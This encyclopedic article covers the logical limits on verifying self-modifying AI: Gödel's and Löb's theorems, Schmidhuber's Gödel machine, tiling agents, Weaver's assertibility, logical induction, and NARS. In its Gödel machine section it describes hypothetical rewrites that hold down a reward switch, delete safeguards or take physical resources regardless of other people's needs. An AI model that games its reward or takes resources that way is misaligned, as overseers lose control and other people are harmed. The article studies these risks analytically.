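# Safety risks of AI systems whose reasoning is not bounded by a consistent axiom set, and proposed containment measures

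## What a consistent axiom set guarantees, and what is lost without one

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems derive all their conclusions from an axiom set, a collection of statements they take as given. Others, including nearly all the systems in wide use today, revise beliefs when evidence arrives, tolerate conflicting beliefs, or follow patterns learned during training. Some of these also change their own code because a new version scored better on a test.

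The difference matters for safety because the strongest assurances researchers have proposed for AI, especially AI that rewrites itself, are mathematical proofs, and a proof depends on its axioms. Where no proof is available, designers fall back on containment, meaning any measure that keeps a system's behaviour or its changes within set limits, whether built into the design or imposed from outside. The hardest cases involve self-modification, which means a change a system makes to its own code, parameters, memory, tools or goals that affects its later behaviour. The resulting version is called the successor, and the rule or procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed change is called the gate.

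### Proof and contradiction

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. It must be possible to check mechanically whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. For example, if the axioms are "every valve on line 3 is shut" and "valve 12 is on line 3", then "valve 12 is shut" follows in one step, and a program can check that step without any information about valves.

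According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either that statement or its negation. A sound system proves only what is true of its intended subject. Every sound system is consistent, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but not every consistent system is sound.

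Consistency matters because, in classical logic, a system that proves one contradiction can prove every statement. Suppose it has proved both A and not-A, and let B be any statement. From A it can derive "A or B", and from that and not-A it can derive B.

1. From A, infer "A or B".
2. Not-A is also available.
3. From "A or B" and not-A, infer B.

Logicians call this result explosion. William of Soissons discovered the argument in the twelfth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996). If B is "this change to the code is safe", a gate that relies on proof and has one contradiction hidden in its axioms could approve any change and attach a formally correct proof. Many paraconsistent logics block the derivation by rejecting step 3, because if A can be both true and false, then "A or B" and not-A can both hold while B is false and not also true.

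There are practical reasons to want a logic in which a contradiction does not imply every statement. In Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, electrons circled the nucleus without radiating energy, but the theory also included Maxwell's equations, which required them to radiate. Physicists drew some inferences from the theory and not others, rather than concluding that electrons do everything imaginable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* makes the general point that a theory can be inconsistent without being absurd, and that the inconsistency may be a fault worth repairing or studying.

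### What Gödel's theorems do and do not establish

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about formal systems. According to the first, in the stronger form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, any consistent formal system that contains a small amount of arithmetic has a statement in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove. Seven axioms about adding one, addition and multiplication are enough arithmetic for this theorem. According to the second, a consistent system that contains slightly more arithmetic cannot prove the statement that expresses its own consistency.

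Gödel's proof assigns numbers to statements and proofs, so that a system able to reason about numbers can also reason about what it can prove. He then constructed a sentence G for which F proves the equivalence "G holds if and only if F has no proof of G". If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, and by the equivalence it would prove not-G, making F inconsistent. (Ruling out a disproof of G takes a somewhat stronger assumption, which Rosser removed by using a different sentence.) The second theorem comes from carrying out the same reasoning inside F. F can prove "if F is consistent, then G", so if F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do.

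Gödel's theorems have long been overused, including in AI safety, where a common claim is that they make every AI unpredictable or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a more careful argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He argues that any framework rich enough to describe a general AI must contain arithmetic, so some safety properties of such systems will be true but unprovable in the framework. Even granting this, a particular property of a particular system may still have a proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a fixed, finite system can be verified at one moment, and his stronger claims are about what follows once the system changes itself.

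Provability is also always relative to a system. A statement that F cannot prove is provable in another system that takes it as an axiom. The incompleteness theorems also do not apply to some useful theories. Alfred Tarski showed that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication, is complete, and so is elementary Euclidean geometry. Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, states that limits of this kind concern all inputs at once, or one specified proof system, and do not make each individual case unsolvable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gives the example of Pythagoras' theorem, which has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

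Unpredictability does not follow from incompleteness. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) treats them as independent limits. Incompleteness limits what a consistent reasoner can deduce, while unpredictability limits how far ahead anyone can forecast with finite precision. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) surveyed theorems about deductive limits and reasonably concluded that they rule out 100% guarantees of security. They also found that some of the theorems are too specific, or rest on unstated assumptions that limit their use.

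A self-modifying system's gate is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts every improvement. Incompleteness in the axioms can make the gate reject some improvements, but it does not affect soundness. The type systems in compilers, which *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) cites as conservative checks, similarly reject some programs that would have run correctly. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a design that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. In a passage that *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) quotes, he concedes that even with unlimited computing power the machine must ignore improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove.

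### Leaving the axioms behind

Everything so far has been deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. In classical logic, adding premises also never invalidates a conclusion already drawn. Induction, which goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, has neither property. If a program has handled ten thousand test inputs correctly, it is reasonable to expect it to handle the next one. But the next one may still crash it, and the conclusion must then be dropped even though the ten thousand observations were correct.

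An AI system may lack a consistent axiom set because its beliefs contradict each other. A large database collects contradictory entries from typing mistakes and conflicting sources, and no general algorithm can find and remove every contradiction. Careful people hold inconsistent beliefs too. Someone who writes a well-researched book believes each claim in it, but also believes that at least one is wrong, because books usually contain errors. Other systems give up fixed axioms on purpose, as in non-axiomatic reasoning, where new evidence can revise any belief about the world.

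A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, has no list of axioms from which its answers follow. It computes each successive piece of text from billions of numbers that training has adjusted. If it writes a proof and a separate program confirms that the proof is valid, the assurance comes from that program. Gödel's theorems do not apply directly to the model's learned reasoning, because that reasoning is not a formal system. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) derives separate limits for language models and offers the comparison with Gödel only as a historical analogy.

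The remaining route is a gate that accepts changes on inductive evidence. A system may reason by strict logic in its daily work and still accept a change to itself because the new version did better in a trial. These routes often coincide. For example, if an agent built on a language model rewrites its own code and keeps whatever scores well, axioms bound neither its reasoning nor its gate. Outsiders can still use their own axioms to prove things about the system or a barrier placed around it, but the system has no internal guarantee.

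### Four guarantees

If the axioms are both consistent and true, and the gate requires a proof before every change, four benefits follow, or nearly follow, that a system without such axioms lacks.

The most basic guarantee is that every accepted change is an improvement. For example, a program might propose to replace its own sorting routine with a faster one. A proof would establish that the new routine sorts every possible list correctly and in fewer steps, while a trial on a thousand lists would establish this only for those thousand. If none of them contained the same number twice, a routine that drops duplicates would pass the trial, and the program would adopt it.

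Goals should also survive the rewrite. For example, a delivery planner may have the goal of cutting journey times while obeying the speed limit. A rewrite that drops the speed limit will do better on any test that measures only time. A proof could rule this out, but it cannot check the successor's future decisions one at a time. According to *Vinge's Principle*, an entry on reasoning about more capable agents, whoever approves a successor must do so without knowing its exact actions. The proof must therefore show that every route the successor might choose obeys the limit.

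Gödel's second theorem limits how far a system can trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms. To accept the successor because it acts only on what it can prove, the system needs an assurance that whatever those axioms prove is true. That assurance would imply that the axioms are consistent, which the system cannot prove from them. The guarantee about goals is therefore weaker than it first appears, even for a system with faultless axioms. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation, announced a technical report by MIRI's Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about its own future versions.

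If the first version of a system is safe and each accepted change provably preserves safety, then every later version is safe. This follows by mathematical induction, which is a form of deduction despite its name. Checks based on evidence don't give the same guarantee, because their errors accumulate. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of passing a harmful change, and these errors are independent. The chance that a hundred accepted changes include no error is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. Small losses can do as much damage as outright errors. If a test cannot detect a loss of quality under half a percent, a hundred such losses in succession could remove about 39% of the system's original quality without a single failed check. Drift is this kind of gradual loss of quality or safety over many changes that each passed a check.

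The last guarantee helps people outside the system audit its decisions and, to a lesser extent, predict them. When a rule-based lending program refuses a loan, an auditor can read the derivation, see that it used the rule on minimum income and a stated salary, and check each step without needing to be cleverer than the program. A learned model that refuses the same loan produces a score from a very large number of parameters. An explanation of that score may help, but the explanation also has to be tested. A derivation is much less useful for predicting a decision than for checking one already made, and according to one argument, nobody could predict the decisions of a sufficiently capable system.

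### Predicting a system and bounding it

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues by contradiction that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a superintelligence will do, even knowing its final goals. A superintelligence is defined as a system smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, that person could make the same decisions by following the predictions. The person would then be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition. As evidence, Yampolskiy points to game-playing programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose developers knew that it would try to win but not which move it would make.

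The argument is sound for exact moves in a complex domain but fails in simple ones. An ordinary person can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and can predict a perfect opponent well enough never to lose. The argument also doesn't depend on whether a system has consistent axioms. A flawless theorem-prover that outperformed its makers would be unpredictable in the same sense, so a consistent axiom set does not guarantee that a system's exact moves can be predicted.

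An observer can become more confident about the outcome of a game while becoming less confident about the individual moves. The essay *Vingean uncertainty* describes RandomBlue, a chess player that picks each move at random, using exactly the probabilities an observer would assign to Deep Blue's next move. The observer has the same expectations for each player's next move but very different expectations about how the game will end. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good one, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

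That confidence depends on knowing what the system is trying to achieve, which is in doubt if the system may have altered its own goal in its last rewrite. Relying on a bound on behaviour requires less knowledge. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that the program will not upset the board. Likewise, an engineer who connects an AI controller to a pump that physically cannot deliver more than 40 litres a minute knows that the flow will not exceed that rate, whatever the controller chooses. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability rules out 100% safe AI for ever, though not safer AI. His proof alone does not show that 100% safe AI is impossible, because a limit can hold for every action even if no one can predict the next one.

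A bound is only as reliable as the description of the world it is based on. Yudkowsky gives the example of a noughts-and-crosses program running on a real computer. If the program could switch its transistors so that they formed a radio transmitter, its options would extend far beyond the nine squares, and perfect knowledge of the game would not be enough to bound what it could do.

### Consistent, and still unsafe

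The same weakness affects proofs. Suppose a controller has the axiom that a tank holds 500 litres, when it actually holds 400. This false axiom need not contradict the others, so the controller can validly prove that pumping 450 litres into the empty tank is safe, and the tank will overflow. Consistency rules out contradictions among the axioms but does not guarantee that they describe the tank correctly.

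Even in pure mathematics, a consistent theory can prove something false. Zach, reviewing Torkel Franzén's guide to the use and abuse of Gödel's theorem, mentions that a consistent theory to which Gödel's theorem applies can be extended in incompatible ways. For example, one can add to standard arithmetic either the statement that standard arithmetic is consistent or the denial of that statement. Both resulting theories are consistent, but they contradict each other, so one of them proves something false. Bohr's theory of the atom contained contradictions, yet it was a better guide to the atom than many consistent but false theories would have been.

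A gate that demands proof protects a bad goal as well as a good one. Yampolskiy notes that the final goals of agents "can be completely arbitrary". If the designers of a news feed define improvement as more minutes of use per day, a sound gate will accept only changes proven to increase that time, and will block any change that would help people stop scrolling.

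## The Gödel machine: a proof before every change

The Gödel machine is the clearest design for a system whose axioms govern every change it makes to itself. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a machine that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. No one has built a complete one, but the design still matters because it shows how much proof could guarantee if the axioms were consistent and the machine had enough time to search for proofs.

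### The parts of the machine

Schmidhuber starts with an ordinary computer that runs for a limited number of steps. Its memory holds a clock, the latest input from outside, the latest output and the software. At the start, the software has two parts that share the processor's time. One deals with the outside world and might be a standard learning algorithm that steers a robot. The other, the proof searcher, looks for proofs about the whole machine, including the proof searcher itself.

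The machine needs a proof before it changes its software, but the design doesn't require a proof that the robot's actions are good. The part that steers the robot acts from the first step onwards and can drive it into a wall.

The proof searcher works from an axiom set that the designers write in advance. It contains six kinds of axiom:

- Hardware axioms describe how each step of computation changes the memory. One example states that the pointer to the current instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps elsewhere.
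- Reward axioms give values to inputs and costs to computations and actions. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input reads 11.
- Environment axioms restrict how the world may respond to the machine's outputs. They may be as weak as "the responses follow some computable probability distribution" or as strong as a full description of a predictable world.
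- Uncertainty axioms supply arithmetic, probability theory and statistics, so that the machine can reason about expected values.
- Initial state axioms give the contents of the memory at the start, including the software. This creates no vicious circle, since a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
- Utility axioms state the overall goal, usually the expected total reward from now until the machine's last step.

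The searcher runs small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, and each builds a proof by calling six fixed instructions. One instruction adds an axiom to the proof, another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines, and a third deletes a line to save memory. None of them can add a line that does not follow, so the machine needs no separate proof checker. A fourth reads part of the memory and adds the observation as a theorem, for example that certain bits had certain values at a certain time, so that the proof can use it as a premise.

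The last two instructions deal with rewrites. One stores a candidate program, and the other, "check", tests whether the latest line of the proof justifies running it. The proof techniques are therefore the machine's proposer, the part of a self-modifying system that suggests changes, and "check" is its gate.

There are infinitely many possible proof techniques, so the searcher rations its time. It gives longer techniques smaller shares, then doubles the total time and starts again. If a technique can find a proof in n steps, the searcher will find that proof after at most a constant multiple of n steps. Computer scientists call this an optimal order of complexity, but the constant can be enormous. With ten possible instructions, a technique 20 instructions long gets about one step in 10^20. Schmidhuber relies on the machine to reduce such delays by rewriting its own searcher.

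### The theorem that triggers a rewrite

The gate accepts only one form of theorem, which Schmidhuber calls the target theorem. Leaving out the notation, it reads:

utility of running the candidate program at time t > utility of keeping the present software running at time t

The time t lies slightly in the future because checking and switching take time. When "check" finds a target theorem, it confirms that t has not passed, changes a single bit from 0 to 1, and hands control to the candidate. The machine has no other way to start the candidate. Once running, the candidate may overwrite everything, including the searcher, the axioms and the gate, except for a few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock and the input.

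This condition is demanding because the right-hand side, the utility of keeping the present software, includes the value of any better rewrite that the continuing search might find later. A proof of the target theorem therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting for an alternative. Schmidhuber calls such a change globally optimal, provided that the utility function can be written in the formal language and the axiom set is consistent.

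As with the controller that had the wrong figure for its tank, though, the axioms must be true as well as consistent for the claim of optimality to hold. The rewrite is also "globally" optimal only relative to the utility function, the machine's resources and the rewrites that its own searcher could produce. A program outside that searcher's reach might be far better.

Schmidhuber also describes a relaxed version that replaces ">" with "≥", so the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse.

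### One rewrite with a proof and one without

For example, a machine might earn one point each time it presses a lever and have a lifetime of 1,000,000 steps. Its first program needs four steps per press. At step 100,000, the searcher finds a routine that needs only two. According to the axioms, installing any new routine takes 1,000 steps, and no routine can press the lever in fewer than two steps.

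- If the machine switches now, it earns (900,000 − 1,000) / 2 = 449,500 points.
- If it never switches, it earns 900,000 / 4 = 225,000 points.
- If it waits k steps and then installs the fastest possible routine, it earns at most k/4 + (899,000 − k)/2 = 449,500 − k/4 points.

The last line covers all later rewrites without listing them. Waiting loses a quarter of a point per step whatever the machine finds, so the target theorem follows and the machine switches. The proof is short because the axioms limit how fast any routine can be. If they had allowed for a one-step routine, the machine would have had to prove that waiting for one was not worthwhile. In a similar example from Schmidhuber, a machine begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, and it can easily prove that it should stop this phase and start pressing a lever.

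Suppose a different machine already presses its lever at full speed and has a second lever within reach. Each press of the second lever yields two points, but the environment axioms state only that it yields between zero and two. A rewrite that moved the machine to the second lever would double its reward. No proof can establish this, because a world in which the second lever yields nothing also satisfies every axiom.

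After 10,000 presses of the lever, the machine can add 10,000 observations to its proof, each recording a payment of two points, but these observations alone prove nothing about the next press. The machine also needs an axiom that connects past payments with future ones, such as a prior probability distribution over the ways a lever might behave. With a suitable prior, it could prove that the second lever has the higher expected payment. What the machine can learn from experience therefore depends on the axioms its designers gave it at the start.

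Even if the axioms imply that a rewrite is useful, the shortest proof may need more memory or time than the machine has left. Schmidhuber accepts this, and replies that where no proof exists, people cannot do much either. That reply is not convincing, because a person who had seen 10,000 rewards of two points would switch to the second lever, and would be right. The person relies on an assumption about levers that the axioms omit, and people routinely make such assumptions without having to state them in advance.

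### What the gate protects

The machine may rewrite its own utility function, but it must first prove that the new function is better by the standard of the old one. Bogus rewards have no value under the present goal, so the machine cannot do what people often suspect and swap that goal for one that promises huge rewards for doing nothing.

The protection covers only the formula as written, which may differ from what its designers intended. Suppose the reward is an input signal, and the axioms imply that a robot arm could hold down the switch that produces it. A rewrite that made the arm do so forever could satisfy the target theorem. Schmidhuber mentions two other rewrites that might worry a designer. If the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action endlessly, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. A machine with a life of 100 years may also find a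 proof that it should spend ten of them building faster hardware from the physical resources around it. Other people's need for those resources is relevant to the proof only if it affects the machine's utility.

The first rewrite may replace both the searcher and the gate, so something has to prevent later rewrites from being destructive. Schmidhuber answers that the utility of the first rewrite includes the effects of everything that comes after it, so a proof that the first is useful also covers the rest. This is correct if the machine has such a proof. He does not explain how the machine could find one when its successor will keep changing itself based on its own proofs, and Gödel's second theorem makes finding one much harder.

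### Löb's theorem and the trusted successor

The logician Martin Löb published the relevant theorem in 1955. Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic to prove basic facts about its own proofs. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T proves A.

T can prove the statement in quotation marks only when it can already prove A, even though anyone who trusts T would accept the statement for every A. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in a few steps.

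1. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A".
2. Add not-A to T as an axiom, and call the result T*. From not-A and step 1, T* proves that T does not prove A.
3. A contradiction in T* would amount to a proof of A in T. Since T* can follow this reasoning, and has proved that T has no proof of A, it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that. So T* is inconsistent.
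5. T together with not-A therefore leads to a contradiction, which means that T proves A.

Now suppose that a system wants to replace itself with a more capable successor. Both follow the same rule, which is to take an action only if T proves it safe. By Vinge's principle, the first system cannot check the successor's actions one by one, so it needs a general assurance, for every action b:

if T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.

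Suppose T proves the assurance for some action b, that if T proves b is safe, then b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that b is safe. If T proves the assurance for every action, it proves that every action is safe, including opening the valve that floods the control room, and the rule permits them all. As long as some action is dangerous, a theory that is right about safety cannot prove this assurance for every action, so the system has no general ground for approving a successor exactly as careful as itself.

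Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) call this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. They model self-modification with tiling agents, whose decision systems approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

The obstacle appears even when one machine relies on another only for a theorem. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that may perform an action once it has established a certain sentence. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same formal system, and the assistant reports a proof of the sentence. The machine can conclude that the system proves the sentence, but not that the sentence is true, so it may not act. It has to obtain the proof and check it line by line, even though the result of the check is already known. This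 is merely tedious for a single theorem, but it doesn't help with a successor, because the successor's proofs don't exist yet.

The Gödel machine also faces this obstacle, because it has no general assurance that acting on its proofs is good. Schmidhuber suggests that it could easily prove the value of doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher, but finding proofs sooner is useful only if acting on them is good. The machine can justify some rewrites without this assurance. The lever machine's new routine, for example, had a known rate of reward and did not depend on any further proofs. The obstacle affects rewrites in which the successor will go on proving things and rewriting itself, and long-run self-improvement requires rewrites of this kind.

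The difficulty also arises outside formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy, become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs, and it proposes two weaker logics that avoid this. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) trace a wider family of problems to the same source. A real agent is part of the world it acts on and has to reason about itself, whereas textbook models place the agent outside that world.

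### Chains of weaker theories

The most direct way round the obstacle is to have the successor reason in a weaker theory. The chain of theories starts with T0. T1 is T0 plus, for every statement A, the axiom "if T0 proves A, then A". T2 extends T1 in the same way, and so on up to T100. A system that reasons in T100 can approve a successor that reasons in T99, which can approve one that reasons in T98. Löb's theorem does not block these approvals, because no theory in the chain has to prove its own soundness.

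Each change uses up a level, however. After a hundred changes, the system reasons in T0 and can't give any assurance about a successor of equal strength. Its power to prove things also shrinks at every step, even though the changes were meant to make it more capable. Starting at a higher level allows more changes, but still only a finite number.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. Weaver calls the constructions clever but says they have a nonstandard flavour, which he thinks is probably unavoidable unless someone restates the problem. The drawback of being nonstandard is easier to see in his own proposal.

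### Assertible instead of true

Weaver keeps the theory at full strength and changes what a machine must know before it acts. He adds a symbol □ for "is assertible", meaning that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. The machine may infer □A from any sentence A. Further axioms let it combine assertible sentences in the usual ways, so if A and "A implies B" are both assertible, B is too. No axiom leads from □A back to A. Weaver also declines to assume that every sentence containing □ is either true or false.

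The system avoids a contradiction because it lacks the axiom that leads from □A to A. Consider a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible, by the rule that leads from A to □A, and also not assertible, by its own meaning. So L is false. If the machine could also infer L from □L, it would conclude that L is not assertible, since L is false. But that is what L states, so L would also be true. Without the axiom, the reasoning stops at "L is false".

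In exchange, the extended system can prove a version of its own soundness, the single sentence that every theorem of the system is assertible. The proof goes through an arbitrary derivation line by line. The axioms are assertible, largely because Weaver adds an axiom to that effect, and each rule of inference leads from assertible premises to an assertible conclusion. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the machine has not proved that its theorems are true.

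Weaver then adds the box rule, which says that whenever a sentence A would license some action, □A ("A is assertible") licenses it too. This solves the problem of the assistant. The assistant's report establishes that the system proves the sentence. The machine infers from this that the sentence is assertible, and the box rule then allows it to act.

The machine now acts on sentences that it has not shown to be true. Weaver proves that this is harmless for statements of arithmetic if the base theory is sound, since the extended system then never proves that a false one is assertible. But consistency alone is not enough. Standard arithmetic plus the denial of its consistency is a consistent but false theory, and if it is the base, the extended system proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. The designers must therefore get the base axioms right, and the machine's proof of its own soundness will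 not reveal a mistake in them.

The box rule also doesn't cover the case that matters most here, a machine that hands over the power to act. The rule deals with one licensed action at a time, but such a machine has to affirm in advance every judgement its successor might make. Weaver's first suggestion is to forbid the successor to act and use it only to prove theorems. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean having a protected layer of code that it may not change. Accepting such a layer means giving up Schmidhuber's idea of a machine with no unmodifiable software.

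His other suggestion lets successors act. Let □□A mean that □A is itself assertible, and so on for longer rows of boxes. Suppose the second agent acts only when it has proved that its action makes the goal assertible with κ2 boxes in front. The first agent can infer that the second agent's conclusion is assertible, which adds one more box. If the first agent's own criterion requires κ1 boxes, where κ1 = κ2 + 1, this meets it exactly. The first agent may therefore activate the second, provided it can also prove that the second will take some action. By the same argument, the second may activate a third, with κ2 = κ3 + 1.

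For a hundred agents, the numbers could run from 100 down to 1. For an endless series, no such whole numbers exist, because a countdown has to stop. Weaver instead treats κ1, κ2, κ3, ... as symbols that satisfy all the equations without having definite values. No contradiction can follow, since a proof uses only finitely many of the equations and ordinary numbers satisfy any finite set of them. He suggests thinking of κ1 as an unspecified, very large number. But if no one could write κ1 down, it is unclear what an engineer should conclude about a real goal that is assertible κ1 times over. Weaver calls the system "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem as posed has a standard solution.

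### Probabilities instead of proofs

The remaining approach is to give up certainty. A reasoner that never treats its conclusions as proved does not need the assurance Löb's theorem rules out, and may only need well-behaved probabilities.

Ordinary probability theory does not supply them, because it does not allow for doubt about mathematics. If A implies B, a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of B as of A. Since "1 + 1 = 2" implies every theorem of arithmetic, such a reasoner must be certain of every digit of π, which a real reasoner with limited time is not. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets out a criterion for reasonable beliefs about statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

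Garrabrant and colleagues describe logical induction as a market. Each day the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 dollars for every statement in a formal language. The price is the reasoner's probability for that statement, and a share pays one dollar if the statement is true. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a slow theorem prover adds to a list of established statements. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if the market cannot be exploited by any trader whose strategy a computer can work out in polynomial time, a common standard for efficient computation. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable algorithm can meet this criterion.

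Much follows from it by one kind of argument. If the prices persistently missed some simple pattern, a trader could exploit the pattern to make unlimited money. Suppose late digits of π are unpredictable and the reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is a 7" at 15 cents. A trader that sold one share for each new digit would gain about five cents per share on average, so the price must settle near 10 cents.

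The same holds for the reasoner's beliefs about itself. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), the shorter account, explains self-trust as the idea that a good reasoner thinking about a hard problem should expect its later beliefs about that problem to be more accurate than its present ones. Formally, today's price for a statement, conditional on next month's price being above 90 cents, should be about 90 cents or more. This is close to "if my later self concludes it, it is true", the kind of principle that a consistent prover cannot adopt in general. A logical inductor can adopt the price version because later confidence raises the present probability without amounting to a proof.

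A logical inductor also acquires a limited trust in its axioms. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor eventually becomes nearly certain on day n that no proof of up to f(n) symbols derives a contradiction from the axioms. The probability it assigns to standard arithmetic being consistent, with no limit on proof length, settles strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the first result is unimpressive alone, since a program that assumed every theory consistent until proven otherwise would achieve the same. A logical inductor also learns in good time to distrust inconsistent theories, even when the shortest contradiction is very long.

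These guarantees do not prove safety, because they hold in the limit, with poor bounds on how soon the prices become reasonable. One theorem shows that if all of a logical inductor's prices are set to zero on day 23, the altered sequence still satisfies the criterion. The theory would therefore not protect a system that decided on day 23 whether to replace its own gate.

Self-trust also concerns the same algorithm's later beliefs, after more computation. A successor with rewritten code is a different algorithm, so the theorem does not cover it. Even if it did, it would only support trust in the accuracy of the successor's beliefs, and a successor with accurate beliefs could still have a damaged goal. A logical inductor has no goals and makes no decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues list this among its drawbacks, and call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

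In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport move from beliefs to decisions. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would choose not to modify its later self. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They begin with an agent that chooses a complete policy at the outset, specifying a response to everything it might observe. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

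The proof takes only a few lines, but Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with it because the agent makes a single choice and so never has to trust a later decision that it can't foresee. They then consider an agent that chooses one action at a time, which can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose that an experimenter asks it twice to press a red or a green button, and wipes its memory of the first choice. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixture pays nothing. An agent that expects its other choice to be red will press red, and would do better to rewrite itself as an agent that plans both choices together. The theorem for this kind of agent has to assume that such cases don't occur. Demski and colleagues call that assumption "bold and unjustifiable", look for a weaker one, and present all their results as sketches.

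### Whether anyone could use such a gate

The practical objection is that useful proofs about learning systems are too hard to find. Part of this objection is outdated. The FAQ in the 2006 version of Schmidhuber's paper includes the complaint that AI systems cannot prove nontrivial theorems without human help, but they now prove hard research theorems. Better theorem provers do not remove the main difficulty, though, which is that a prover has so little to start from when the subject is a learning system.

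Suppose a hospital wants to replace the trained parameters of a network that reads X-rays. The target theorem would have to compare the old and new versions on all future patients, and no axiom describes those patients. A trial on 5,000 images would provide evidence for the theorem but would not prove it. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) responds to this difficulty by replacing the proof with a statistical certificate. Schmidhuber would add axioms of probability and have the machine prove a statement about expected values. That is possible in principle, but the result is only as reliable as the assumed distribution of patients, which someone has to estimate from data. The Gödel machine therefore fails as a plan for building today's learning systems.

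Defenders of the Gödel machine can reply that it remains useful as a standard for judging weaker gates. The target theorem states what a gate would ideally establish, which is that making a change now gives higher utility over the system's remaining life than waiting, including the effects of all later changes. A designer can compare another gate with this standard to see what is missing. For example, a gate that accepts whichever version scores higher on a benchmark measures performance on a sample of tasks instead of utility over the system's remaining life. It also compares the new version only with existing ones, so it may accept a small gain that prevents a larger one later.

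*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) compares the Gödel machine with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that modifies itself and relies on benchmark results where Schmidhuber required proof. It also points out that a proof of improvement is always relative to a stated utility and does not show that an agent can solve problems beyond its resources. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a scheme for self-improving language models to Schmidhuber's protocol, proves that the two are equivalent, and extends his optimality guarantee to the scheme. This requires an axiom system and a utility function from outside, as data that the program may read but not change. A language model does not come with either, so anyone who wants the guarantee must first write them.

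The standard should not require what no gate can do. The Gödel machine misses useful changes, but so must other sound gates, because *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no computable gate that always returns an answer can be both sound and complete when the proposed changes may depend on the gate itself. The standard also should not require a test-based gate to prove that every future judgement of its successor will be right, since by Löb's theorem even a Gödel machine with faultless axioms could not prove this about a successor that reasons as it does.

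## NARS: a reasoner that accepts contradictory beliefs

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) counts the 10,000 lever payments as evidence about the next one, without the axiom the Gödel machine needed to learn from them. Its designer, the computer scientist Pei Wang of Temple University, also built it to keep working when its beliefs contradict each other.

NARS is the clearest implemented example of non-axiomatic reasoning, and researchers still use it. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists a driver-warning project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and several projects at Cisco, all of which combined NARS with other techniques. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents a benchmark for language reasoning that keeps a test item only if one version of NARS runs it and gets the expected answer.

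### Evidence in place of axioms

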